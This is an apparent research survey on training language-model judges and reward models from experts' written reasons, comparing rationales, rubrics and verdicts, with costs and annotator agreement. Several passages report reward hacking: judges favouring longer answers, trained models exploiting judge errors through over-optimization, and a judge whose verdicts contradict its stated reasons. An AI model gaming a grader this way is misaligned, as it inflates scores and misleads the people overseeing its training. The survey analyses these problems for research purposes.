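Zou and Xu chose the version after five passes as their main result. For the literary pairs, the effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.50, meaning the average change was half the standard deviation of the changes across pairs. If the changes followed a bell curve, the gap would have widened in about 14 of the 20 pairs and narrowed in the rest. For the factual pairs, d was −0.12. They conclude that the training made the model more sensitive to literary constraints in particular.

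The statistical evidence for this is weak. The paper picked the fifth pass because it had the best p-value and effect size, then reported that same p-value, 0.041, as the result. Multiplying it by seven, the simplest correction for choosing among seven tests, gives 0.29. That correction is too strict because the seven versions come from one training run and resemble each other, but some correction is still needed. A two-sided test would also roughly double the p-value.

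A significant result for fiction and an insignificant one for facts also do not prove that the two differ. A rough calculation from the published effect sizes gives a two-sided p of about 0.08 for the difference between the groups, before allowing for the choice of version.

The measure is hard to interpret. Before training, the average literary gap already favoured the better options by 14.37, and training widened it to 23.94, but Zou and Xu don't report how many pairs the model ranked correctly before or after. They also give no unit for the gap. The average gap in their earlier paper was 0.37 bits per token, so these much larger figures may be totals over all the tokens in an option, in which case long options would count for more.

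Two other results suggest that training also did some damage. One is that the loss on the 11 held-out explanations rose throughout, from about 2.7 after the first pass to 4.6 after the last. This means the probability the model gave a typical token in those explanations fell from about 6.5% to about 1%. Zou and Xu reply that this loss measures wording, while their own measure captures judgment. That can be true, because a model can become overconfident about wording while it improves at ranking. But they trained the model to predict the expert's explanations, and it got worse at predicting the ones it hadn't seen.

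Zou and Xu also tested the model on 20 literary passages published after its original training data ended, to answer the objection that they had written the main benchmark around their own theory. The log-probability per token fell from −2.89 to −3.70, which made a typical token roughly half as probable as before. It fell slightly less for factual passages. They attribute the drop to a general narrowing of the model's predictions and say that it doesn't contradict the main result. However, they had written beforehand that a rise would mean the model was more likely to produce good literature, so the fall should count against them.

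The experiment also included no copies of the model trained, for comparison, on rubric scores, bare verdicts or ordinary essays about fiction, so any text about stories might have had the same effect, with or without expert reasoning.

The researchers believe the explanations must together cover the writer's craft, the audience and real life, but they refuse to test this by removing one kind of explanation. They argue that splitting a judgment by dimension would repeat the mistake of a rubric. However, they could use the counts they plan to publish to leave out whole explanations without splitting any of them. They nevertheless conclude that the experiments show all three kinds must be present.

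Finally, nobody evaluated anything the model wrote. Zou and Xu explain that with so few examples, their style imposes a strong template on the model's writing, which makes better judgment hard to separate from imitation. This is a good reason to be cautious about any test of the model's prose, and it supports the worry that training on traces teaches style first.

### Two claims about uncertainty and writing

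Zou and Xu rely on mathematics to support conclusions that the experiment can't. They claim that an expert explanation with real information in it can never increase a model's uncertainty. This comes from a theorem of information theory:

H(X | Y, Z) ≤ H(X | Y)

Learning Z in addition to Y can't raise uncertainty about X on average, but a particular value of Z can. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the editor prefers Scene A, which is an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. The editor's note has an 80% chance of making the reader certain of A and a 20% chance of mentioning a different narrator, which would leave the reader at 50%. The average uncertainty after reading the note is 0.2 bits, but in the second case it rises to 1 bit, and the reader is right to be less sure.

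A larger problem is that the theorem compares uncertainty with and without conditioning under one fixed probability distribution, while fine-tuning changes the model's weights and so replaces the distribution. The fine-tuned model could be more uncertain, or confidently wrong, without contradicting the theorem. Zou and Xu say that training lowered the model's uncertainty in context, but they report only the difference I, which could also grow because passages became more surprising without context. On the published passages, surprise in context went up.

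They also claim that a model that judges better must write better. A language model writes by sampling from a set of probabilities, and it can judge a text by how probable the text is under that same set. They argue that people can be good critics but bad novelists because people use separate mental systems for reading and writing, whereas a model uses the same weights for both.

A model can get better at ranking two texts while becoming less likely to write the better one. Suppose a model gives the good continuation of a story a probability of 2% and the bad one 1%. After training, it gives them 1% and 0.1%. Its preference for the good continuation has risen from two to one to ten to one, but it will write that continuation half as often. The lost probability has moved to continuations that weren't in the test. The reported results fit this pattern, with a wider gap between options and a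 lower probability for published fiction.

The training task also differs from the writing task, because the model learned to explain a story, not to write its next paragraph. Zou and Xu accept that their argument holds only when judging and writing happen in the same context. They also contradict it in *QUIET*, where they compare models to literary critics and warn that a model that picks the best continuation may not be able to write one as good.

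### Reasons taken from scientific papers

In *MUSE*, Cohen and Hope (2026) ran a controlled comparison of the kind Zou and Xu left out, using science instead of fiction. They extracted 32,557 problems from research papers, along with each problem's solution and the scientists' stated reason for choosing it. For example, the problem might be a difficulty in training a robot, the solution a method that overcomes it, and the reason an explanation of why the method suits the difficulty. They trained one copy of a model to give the solution directly and another to write the reason before the solution. Both copies also went through reinforcement learning, with another model judging their answers.

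GPT-5 then scored solutions to 156 new problems from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written them. The results for Qwen3-32B were:

| Quality | Trained on solutions | Trained on reasons and solutions | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.09 | 3.80 | 4.21 |
| Feasibility | 6.89 | 7.18 | 7.21 |
| Technical detail | 3.22 | 4.05 | 4.53 |

The copy of Qwen3-32B trained with reasons gave the better solution to 63% of the problems, and the copy trained without them did so for 21%. But the original model beat both copies. Training on solutions alone made the model's solutions less novel and less technically detailed, and adding reasons reversed a little under two-thirds of those losses. The other model tested was a version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size, and its scores after the two kinds of training differed by at most 0.08 points on any quality.

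Cohen and Hope tested 14 factors that might predict when reasons helped Qwen3-32B more, using one part of the problems, and checked the results on the rest. Neither a problem's complexity, its length nor its scientific field had an effect that replicated. The original model's competence on a problem did predict how much reasons helped Qwen3-32B, but the relationship was reversed for the DeepSeek model.

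The only condition that held for both models was that reasons helped more when they led to a more elaborate solution. The model may have worked the idea out more fully, or GPT-5 may rate longer answers higher. Cohen and Hope argue that padding doesn't explain this, because the reason-trained copy's solutions were 17.8 words longer than its rival's when they won and 13.2 words longer when they lost. But a judge that favored longer answers would produce the same pattern.

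The design also leaves open how the reasons helped. The copy trained on them writes a reason before each solution, so it does more computation before giving its solution. That extra step might explain the benefit, whatever the reasons in the training data contained. Training a third copy on reasons shuffled between problems would help show whether their content mattered.

The reasons came from scientists, but language models extracted and rewrote them. Another model audited a sample and judged 74.3% of the reasons to be the scientists' own justification and 61.5% of the records to be fully correct. Better data might therefore show a larger benefit. Scientists also write such justifications to persuade reviewers, so even a perfect extraction would record the argument they published rather than how they found the method.

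### Reasoning that people wrote for the purpose

The most direct test of human-written reasoning comes from mathematics. For *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked former competition mathematicians to solve 50 problems and write out their thinking in great detail. After fine-tuning on these solutions, Qwen2.5-32B solved 5.5% of 256 hard competition problems. It solved 19.3% when fine-tuned instead on traces that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, had written for the same 50 problems.

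The volunteers revised their solutions three times. They added headings such as "But wait..." to mark a mistake, then a section for trying out simple cases. None of the revisions helped, and accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 5.0%. Length is unlikely to explain the low accuracy, because the last version averaged about 3,200 tokens per solution and the machine traces about 3,400.

Du and colleagues noticed that people usually write up a solution after finding it, and so tend to put conclusions before the steps that support them. The reasoning model's traces show each step as it arises. Ericsson and Simon drew the same distinction between explaining a decision and thinking aloud while making it. *Med-CoReasoner* (2026) offers similar evidence from medicine. It replaced rationales written by someone who already knew the answer with traces that reasoned forward from the question, and models trained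 on the new traces scored over 5 points higher. However, the new traces also had a different author, GPT-5-mini, and that change may explain some of the gain.

Unfamiliar wording may matter as much as the order of the steps. When Du and colleagues had a language model rewrite the volunteers' final solutions, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 7.8% with one set of instructions and to 10.0% with another, which produced rewrites less than half as long as the originals. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), models learned more from their own traces than from those of the stronger DeepSeek-R1. *Hint Tuning* attributes this to a model having to adapt to a new style and improve its reasoning at once when it learns from a foreign trace. If so, an editor's notes would be even harder to learn from, because they differ more from a model's own writing.

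Small models also struggle with long traces. Du and colleagues trained the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 on the machine traces, and both did about as well as, or worse than, a 72B mathematics model that isn't a reasoning model. The 32B version had beaten that model by 19.3% to 11.7%. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), over 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5B model trained on long DeepSeek traces came from the model repeating itself. *RLKD* (2025) argues that fine-tuning can't teach the branching structure of reasoning at any length, because the model copies one finished path without learning how the author chose between paths. It instead uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for matching that structure.

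Human reasoning could still be useful as training data despite these results. Competition problems reward long searches for a single answer, which reasoning models are trained to do, whereas an editor has to notice what matters in a scene. The volunteers also wrote their solutions, and a recording of someone talking through a first attempt might teach a model more. Du and colleagues remain optimistic about small sets of carefully chosen human reasoning and have published all four versions of their data so others can try.

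## Training judges and reward models on written reasons

Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce an expert's written reasons, but a developer can also use those reasons to grade the model's own. The model compares two texts, writes its reasons, and receives a reward when its reasons match the expert's. Researchers have mostly tried this with generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict.

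When a judge writes reasons for its verdict, developers usually reward only the verdict. If the better answer is also the longer one in 70% of the training pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer gets 70% of the available reward without assessing quality. This is most harmful when developers use the judge to train another model, because that model can then raise its score just by writing more.

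Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, measured a shortcut of this kind. They trained an ordinary reward model, which gives only a score, on comparisons of English answers. When both answers were short, it picked the better one 84.6% of the time. When the worse answer was long, its accuracy fell to 59.8%.

A judge's written reasons can reveal that it chose the right answer for the wrong reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants adverts for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human experts preferred the second answer because the first left out the game's name, used hashtags and broke the limit. They also noted that the second left out the idea of playing in advance, which the user had requested. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the second answer too, but it praised the emoji and a heading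 that said "Under 100 Characters". It found none of the experts' four points, while the larger o3 model found three.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that AI safety researchers normally use for a model that behaves well to hide its real goals. Nothing in the example suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything, and reliance on superficial cues is enough to explain its behavior.

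### HelpSteer3

Correcting a judge's reasons requires many examples of good ones. Much of the research uses annotations that NVIDIA released in 2025, which *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes. More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries wrote feedback on chatbot answers. Each piece of feedback was two to ten sentences long, in English, and began with a set phrase that rated the answer from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", followed by free text.

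Annotators for science and programming needed a relevant degree or work experience. But nearly half of the answers were on general topics, which had looser requirements, so a large share of the feedback comes from careful readers who aren't specialists. Three to five people assessed each answer, and the researchers kept the three whose ratings agreed most, because the outliers they inspected tended to be mistaken.

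The companion collection, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, contains 40,476 comparisons between two answers. Here the annotators justified each choice in only one or two sentences.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues used the longer feedback to improve answers. A separate group of annotators revised about 14,500 answers using the feedback. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.3 70B to write feedback and another to revise an answer based on it. When a user sends a prompt, a third model drafts an answer, the feedback model comments on it, and the editing model revises it.

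At first, the editing model left about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback described clear faults. The researchers suspect it had learned to copy because human editors keep most of the original words, so copying predicts most of the tokens correctly. They solved this with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had learned to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged copies.

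The system raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. A stronger model improved only from 85.0 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error. To find out whether the feedback mattered, the researchers trained another editing model on the same revisions without the feedback. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained with feedback scored higher on Arena Hard (86.4 against 84.5) but lower on the easier prompts of AlpacaEval (64.4 against 67.4). Detailed criticism may help only when an answer has a problem that is hard to find.

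The researchers also ran a small test with people, using a version of the system that wrote more drafts and more feedback. The revised answer was better in 16 of the 44 usable comparisons, worse in 7 and about the same in 21. If revision made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Wang, Liu and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, used the HelpSteer3 annotations to train judges. A language model first split the human reasons for each comparison into a checklist of separate points. On a test set of 1,000 comparisons, GPT-5 produced an average of 4.4 points per comparison.

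The judge then lists its own reasons in order of importance and gives a verdict. Another model matches the two lists. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so a vague remark can't earn credit for several. The reward for reasons is

R(reasons) = (sum of Pₖ for every matching reason) / n

Here n is the number of human points, k is a matching reason's position in the judge's list, and Pₖ is the share of the first k reasons that match. Suppose there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons match. The reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the same two reasons came fourth and fifth, it would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16. The reward is therefore higher when matching reasons come earlier in the judge's list.

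The last step multiplies this by the reward for the verdict, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong:

reward = R(reasons) × R(verdict)

A correct verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing, and neither does a perfect list of reasons followed by the wrong verdict.

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared this with training on verdicts alone, keeping everything else the same. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can recognise the better answer despite misleading style, and JudgeBench tests judges on difficult questions of knowledge and reasoning. For the last two rows of the table, they used the larger judge to train another model and scored that model's answers on a newer version of Arena Hard.

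| Test | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, 14B judge | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| RM-Bench, 30B judge | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench, 14B judge | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| JudgeBench, 30B judge | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Trained model, hard prompts | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Trained model, creative writing | 62.0 | 69.1 |

The gains are substantial except on hard prompts, where the margins of error overlap. They are better evidence for written reasons than most of the fine-tuning experiments provide, because the verdict-only judges learned from the same comparisons and could still reason before answering.

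The next table shows the average share of human points that the judges found, for the general test set and for 207 comparisons of creative writing, which here includes essays, film reviews and popular science as well as fiction.

| Judge | General | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

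Training on verdicts alone made the judge's written reasons worse. The share that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, as if the judge had picked a winner first and justified the choice afterward. Rewarding reasons almost eliminated this.

But on creative writing, the share of human reasons that the judge found rose by only 1.4 points after training. The reward for reasons prevented a decline but taught the judge little about what people value in writing. The model trained with this judge still improved by 7 points on creative prompts, which Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute to requirements such as word limits and compulsory elements. If they are right, most of the gain came from checking instructions more carefully, which is different from what an editor would contribute.

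They also tried rewarding the judge only for its reasons. It then gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons, because correct verdicts earned no reward. They mention this only briefly and give no figures, but it is a warning that a model's verdict may not follow from its stated reasons.

When limited to five reasons, the best of 19 leading models found only about 40% of the points human annotators made. This may be weaker evidence of a shortcoming in the models than it seems, because two people who agree on a verdict can also give different reasons. A fairer standard would be how many of one annotator's points another annotator finds independently.

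### What the checklist loses

The annotators write freely, but the judge is trained against a list of criteria drawn from what they wrote. This is a compromise between rationales and rubrics, since people don't have to fill in a preset form and a program can still apply the criteria thousands of times. The list is much like a prompt-specific rubric, except that it is used to grade the judge's reasons.

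The conversion loses some of the explanation, because the splitting model is instructed to keep only specific problems or errors and to leave out neutral, vague or conflicting statements. In one case, annotators compared two answers about whether Margaret Thatcher hypnotised her ministers. The model discarded a comment that an answer had named the right minister, because another annotator's comment conflicted with it.

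These instructions would probably reduce the editor's note on the kitchen scene to two points, that Scene B tells the reader the girl is terrified and that the spoons in Scene A are unnecessary. They would remove the girl's habit of looking away because it isn't a fault in either scene, and the neighbour at the window because the neighbour appears in neither. A judge could match both remaining points by learning that stories shouldn't name emotions, without connecting the telling to the narrator.

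Even a more generous split that kept "the telling is restrained" and "the girl looks away from what frightens her" as separate points could lose the connection between them. A judge that listed both without relating them would get full credit, while one that explained in a single sentence that the restraint works because the girl looks away would get credit for only one, since each reason can match only one point. The rule against vague remarks also penalises the kind of reasoning that Zou and Xu most want to preserve.

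A developer could avoid this by keeping the whole connection as a single point, such as "the restraint conveys fear because this girl looks away". The checklists for the creative-writing test, which a different model produced from different instructions, sometimes do this. One includes the point that a film review's sharp style suits the film's tone. But that model still removed the comment that a piece "flows naturally" for being too vague, even though an editor may not be able to say anything more specific about how a sentence sounds.

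### Looking for the decisive reason

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to check a judge's reasons. This model reads a reference explanation, picks out what decided the verdict, and checks whether the judge's reasons mention it. The judge doesn't have to find every point. It earns 1 if it passes this check and its verdict is right, and 0 otherwise.

In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. According to the reference explanation, the better answer is the one that comforts the user. A judge that chooses this answer because of its bullet points receives no reward, even though its verdict is right. Because the second model assesses the explanation as a whole, this method could preserve the link between the kettle and the girl, provided that model identifies the link as decisive.

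However, Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, it combined the comments of three annotators, but for most of the training data it was given only which answer had won, with no human explanation, and inferred the reason. R-Align therefore mostly trains a judge to match Gemini's explanation of a recorded preference, and it has the same weakness as the traces that Zhang and colleagues inferred from ratings.

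Judges with similar verdict accuracy can still differ in important ways. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B chose the right HelpSteer3 answer 74.7% and 74.1% of the time, but the reasons failed the check in 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. When Lai and colleagues used each judge to train a small model, the model trained with RRM-32B got worse and the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved.

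Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse, as in the Qwen team's experiment. It raised Qwen3-14B's failure rate from 40.0% to 46.9%, while R-Align lowered it to 29.2%. Models trained with the R-Align judges also scored higher on average across eight benchmarks, at 61.7 against 59.4 with the larger judge and 59.7 against 57.6 with the smaller one. With the smaller judge, however, the score for following precise instructions fell from 30.3 to 26.9.

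Lai and colleagues accept that a verdict can have several valid reasons, but they argue that the strongest models' low failure rate on the check suggests the reasons are fairly objective. Strong models may instead pass because they reason like Gemini, which wrote the references and graded the test. Gemini itself had the lowest failure rate on HelpSteer3, at 5.6%. Gemini's grading agreed well with people's in a check of 53 cases, but that check tested only whether a judge's reasons matched the reference, not whether the reference was right.

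### Grading reasons without a reference

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) object to reference explanations altogether, because a judge may have a good reason that isn't in the reference, or may repeat the reference's conclusion while relying on false claims. Their method, DeCert, needs a human verdict for each pair but no human reasons.

DeCert gives the judge's explanation three scores between 0 and 1. Soundness is whether the two answers support its claims and whether its inferences follow. Coverage is whether it deals with the important differences, which a model has listed without seeing the explanation or its verdict. Decision support is whether the supported claims justify the verdict. The overall quality is

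quality = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3)

An explanation that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43 overall, rather than the ordinary average of 0.63, so good coverage can't fully make up for a verdict that doesn't follow from the explanation.

For each training pair, Sun and colleagues generate eight judgments, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. A correct verdict always ranks above an incorrect one. When all eight verdicts are correct, the verdicts alone can't rank the judgments. DeCert then takes the best and worst explanations and, if their scores differ enough, trains the judge to make the better one more likely. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs are of this kind.

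With DeCert, a Llama judge scored 67.0 on RM-Bench, compared with 63.3 when trained on verdicts from the same data. A Qwen judge scored 76.2, compared with 73.5. Their JudgeBench scores were 3.5 and 3.7 points higher. On the human checklists from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the match with people's reasons rose from 0.206 before training to 0.262, although DeCert used none of those reasons. Some of the other methods' gains from written reasons may therefore come from penalising bad arguments, which a model can do without an expert's explanation.

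The researchers also edited about 1,000 answers to change an important fact, then checked whether the judge's explanation changed with it. The share of the Llama judge's explanations that changed rose from 64.5% to 88.9%. This resembles testing a rationale on altered scenes. It shows that explanations change with the evidence but, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, not that they reflect how the model reached its verdict.

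DeCert also brings back preset dimensions and the weighted sum. It scores whether an explanation supports its verdict, and for general tasks it weights correctness and following instructions at 0.30 each, completeness at 0.25 and clarity at 0.15. An explanation might prefer Scene A but concede that Scene B is clearer and more complete, and treat the other two criteria as tied. The weights would then favour B by 0.40, so the explanation would get only 0.30 for decision support, while one that made the same concessions but chose B would get 0.70. None of the four criteria covers the editor's best argument, although explanations that chose B would still rank at the bottom because they contradict the editor's verdict.

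### Collecting new feedback as the model changes

Even a good judge can become unreliable during training because the model it grades learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, much as models learn to game rubrics. Ye and Benton (2026) tried to prevent this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* by periodically collecting new expert feedback and using it to update the judge.

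The "expert" in this study was a stronger language model, and no person gave feedback. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed 1,000-word stories written by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for AI alignment experiments. Ye and Benton intended this setup as a small-scale imitation of human experts supervising a model.

For each text, the expert model wrote a detailed assessment and a score. A copy of the smaller model learned from these assessments and then served as the judge in reinforcement learning. To set a ceiling, the researchers also trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments and raised scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then calculated how much of this improvement each cheaper method achieved:

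share recovered = (method's score − starting score) / (ceiling − starting score)

| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with the expert's grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Small model with a rubric based on expert assessments | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Small model fine-tuned on expert assessments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

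With only a third as many assessments, the fine-tuned judge recovered the full improvement on stories too. Rubrics did much worse, and for research plans they were no better than the original grading prompt. But each rubric summarised only about ten assessments, while fine-tuning used thousands, so the table doesn't show that a judge learns more from prose than from a rubric containing the same information.

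Ye and Benton trained another judge on as many assessments as their largest fine-tuning run used, but kept only the scores. Within 200 steps of each update to this judge, training on its scores was making the stories worse by the expert's standard, a problem known as over-optimization. The judge trained on full assessments was much more robust, and the researchers could train the model for 800 steps between updates to that judge.

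In a smaller run, a judge trained on the written feedback without the scores did as well as one trained on both, recovering about 80% of the improvement. Experts might therefore be able to skip the scores.

The score-only judge was also at a disadvantage because it predicted a number immediately, while the other judges wrote an assessment first. Some of the other judges' robustness may come from reasoning before scoring rather than from the content of the expert's words. The same doubt applies to Zhang and colleagues' comparison of ratings and reasoning traces.

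The savings might not carry over to human experts. Claude writes long, orderly assessments that another language model can easily imitate, whereas the mathematicians' solutions that Du and colleagues collected were hard for a model to learn from. Claude also judged whether the stories had improved, so the results show that Qwen learned to write stories that Claude rates more highly. The method still needs a lot of feedback, since the smallest fine-tuning run on stories started with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 at each update.

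### When training on verdicts improves the reasons

*SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that training a model on verdicts always damages the reasons it gives. The paper trained a model to compare two Japanese recordings of a sentence with an English original. The model judges the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults, picks an overall winner, and points to sounds that support its verdicts.

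Twenty Japanese listeners gave verdicts on comparisons but did not explain them. The researchers used about 300 of these comparisons to find which acoustic measurements agreed with the listeners' verdicts. They gave the useful measurements to Gemini 3.1 Pro as hints, and Gemini wrote verdicts and reasons for more than 10,000 further comparisons. The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model on Gemini's output and trained it further with reinforcement learning.

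Human listeners found that the model's reasons became more specific and more often referred to a particular place in the recording, even though the reinforcement learning never directly rewarded the wording of the reasons. The opposite happened to the judges trained on HelpSteer3 verdicts.

The two results can both be right. The speech model had already learned from fine-tuning to cite particular sounds, and noticing an odd pause may be the easiest way to judge timing correctly. With chatbot answers, a judge relying on a general impression of detail or polish often picks the same winner as one that checks carefully. The studies also measured different things: the speech listeners judged how specific the reasons were, while the Qwen team measured how well they matched people's own reasons. A reason can be very specific without being what decided anyone's preference.

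Speech also seems to suit preset dimensions better than fiction does. An equally weighted sum of the listeners' verdicts on the five qualities predicted their overall preference 93.0% of the time. If qualities combine this simply, a free-text explanation has fewer connections among them to preserve.

Huo and colleagues also found that wrong verdicts could come with persuasive reasons. If experts choose among explanations written by a model, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, a convincing explanation could lead them to accept a wrong verdict.

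## Cost, agreement and scale

A developer with a fixed budget can buy a few long records of an expert's judgment or many short ones. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125 an hour. The table uses that rate for everyone, including both the expert and the questioner in the dialogues that Zou and Xu recorded.

| Record | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two legal answers | 1.92 minutes, one person | $4 |
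| Rubric score for one legal answer | 4.73 minutes, one person | $10 |
| Spoken rationale, at 20 an hour | 3 minutes, two people | $12.50 |
| Spoken rationale, at 10 an hour | 6 minutes, two people | $25 |
| Spoken rationale, at the rate in Zou and Xu's experiment | 9 minutes, two people | $37.50 |

Zou and Xu's figure of nine minutes per sample seems to leave out editing time, although they say editing is included. Three hours of talk divided by 20 samples already comes to nine minutes. Every ten minutes of editing would add about $21 to the cost of a sample.

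These prices are only a rough guide, because the lawyers judged legal documents while Zou and Xu discussed detective fiction. The lawyers' times also include reading the answers, while the dialogue times probably exclude reading the stories. The records also contain different amounts of information, so a $25 rationale is good value if it replaces ten comparisons, but the money is wasted if the model learns only its style.

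The lawyers' times are medians, which are too low for budgeting because some judgments take much longer. If every judgment had taken the median time, the lawyers would have needed about 170 hours. They took 242, even excluding 56 records longer than half an hour. Yang and colleagues valued large-firm lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour, so a comparison costs $32 and a rubric score $79.

A single comparison is also not very reliable. Seventeen comparisons would cost $68, and the majority would be right about 93% of the time. If each lawyer is right 57% of the time, as the experiment that balanced length implies, the same accuracy would take about 110 lawyers and $440. Yang and colleagues accept that comparisons may be quick partly because people rely on shortcuts such as length.

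### Spreading the cost of a rubric

Someone has to write a rubric before anyone can score with it. Yang and colleagues call rubrics costly to create but give no price. Suppose an expert spends two hours writing one and a colleague spends an hour reviewing it, for a total of $375. The cost of each use is then

cost per use = $375 / n + g

Here n is the number of answers scored and g is the cost of scoring each one. If a lawyer scores three answers at $10 each, the full cost per score is $135. With 100 answers, it falls to $13.75.

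Grading with a model reduces g to almost nothing. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, GPT-4.1 graded school essays for about 0.4 cents each. At that rate, with 100 answers, each score would cost $3.75, nearly all of it for writing the rubric.

Reuse helps less when every prompt needs its own rubric. In the medical training run that Rezaei and colleagues described, each of 12,519 prompts received 80 answers, or about a million in total. Grading them at 0.4 cents each would cost about $4,000, while writing all the rubrics at $375 each would cost $4.7 million. This explains why developers have models write most prompt-specific rubrics, and why a preset form that covers every prompt remains attractive despite its faults.

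Developers can also spread the cost of other records, such as comparisons and rationales, over many answers. A reward model trained on comparisons or a judge trained on rationales can score any number of new answers, though developers who use a rubric don't have to pay for that training.

### How much time reasons add

An expert who has already read a piece and reached a verdict might need little extra time to record the reason. The film-review study by Zaidan and colleagues partly supports this. Highlighting evidence roughly doubled the time for most annotators, but giving the verdict and the highlights together took 4% to 38% less time than doing the two tasks separately. The researchers explain that annotators have to find some evidence to classify a review at all, so the extra work is mainly in marking it.

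*Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) found that rationales added much less time. Crowd workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search, and some were also asked to paste in two or three sentences from the page as support. Workers who had done at least 20 tasks took an average of 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without it. Newcomers took longer when they had to supply one. A later article on this work, *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), also reports almost no extra time once workers are experienced.

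Asking for the excerpt also improved the judgments. A single worker's accuracy on whether a page was relevant rose from 65% to 80%, even though the researchers ignored the excerpts when calculating it. Three workers who gave excerpts were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 86% for five who didn't. With experienced workers, the group of three would need 87 seconds of paid time in total and the group of five would need 135, so requiring reasons could save money.

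McDonnell and colleagues think that requiring workers to support their relevance judgments with quotations made them more careful and made cheating less tempting. An editor who already reads carefully would probably benefit less from this. In Wilson and Schooler's experiment, students who gave reasons for their jam ratings agreed less with experts, but the relevance of a web page is easier to justify than the taste of jam because workers can quote the page.

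Thorough annotation can cost far more. For *ERASER* (2019), a collection of tests for models that give evidence for their answers, annotators had to mark all the relevant evidence in a document. Film reviews took an average of five minutes each. Medical professionals took 31 minutes per document and received about $13, but the same work would cost $65 at $125 an hour. Crowd workers took 21 minutes on passages of roughly 800 to 1,500 tokens, far longer than the researchers had expected, so their $1.50 payment came to little more than $4 an hour.

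The people in these studies all selected existing text, which is much easier than writing the editor's note about the kettle. The studies give developers some reason to ask for a short rationale with each verdict, but they don't show what it costs to have a specialist explain a difficult judgment in their own words.

Zou and Xu also argue that their dialogues produce counterfactuals at almost no extra cost. They cite an estimate that writing a counterfactual version of an existing example by hand takes four to five minutes, which would cost $8 to $10 at the lawyers' rate. But counterfactuals were rare in their samples, so the dialogues replaced very little of that work.

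### Measuring agreement

Before training on experts' records, a developer will want to know whether different experts would have produced similar ones. For scores and labels, the simplest measure is how often two people give the same answer, but this can be misleading. If two editors each reject 90% of scenes at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea to more than two people, correct for this:

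κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the editors agree 85% of the time, kappa is only 0.17. If each editor rejected half the scenes, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. For scores from 1 to 5, weighted kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

In the web-page study, asking for excerpts raised Fleiss' kappa from 0.61 to 0.79. But in *ER-Test* (2022), kappa was slightly lower with explanations (0.70) than with labels alone (0.74). *ER-Test* had already removed workers who submitted careless answers, which may have left less room for improvement.

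Yang and colleagues compared each lawyer's choice with the majority choice of the other lawyers who had judged the same two quality levels on the same task. The two choices matched 66.2% of the time. The lawyers had usually seen different versions of the answers, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Research on marking students' work suggests that people can agree well using either format. Yang and colleagues, citing a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby, report that rubrics can produce high agreement between raters because they limit what raters attend to and give them fewer aspects to judge. Some of the agreement may therefore come from leaving out whatever the raters would have disagreed about.

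Kappa can't be applied directly to free text, because two editors will almost never write the same note. McDonnell and colleagues compared excerpts by the characters they had in common. This works for passages copied from the same page but is a poor way to compare explanations. "The kettle tells me she's frightened" and "her silence shows her fear" make nearly the same point with few words in common. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but changes almost none of its characters.

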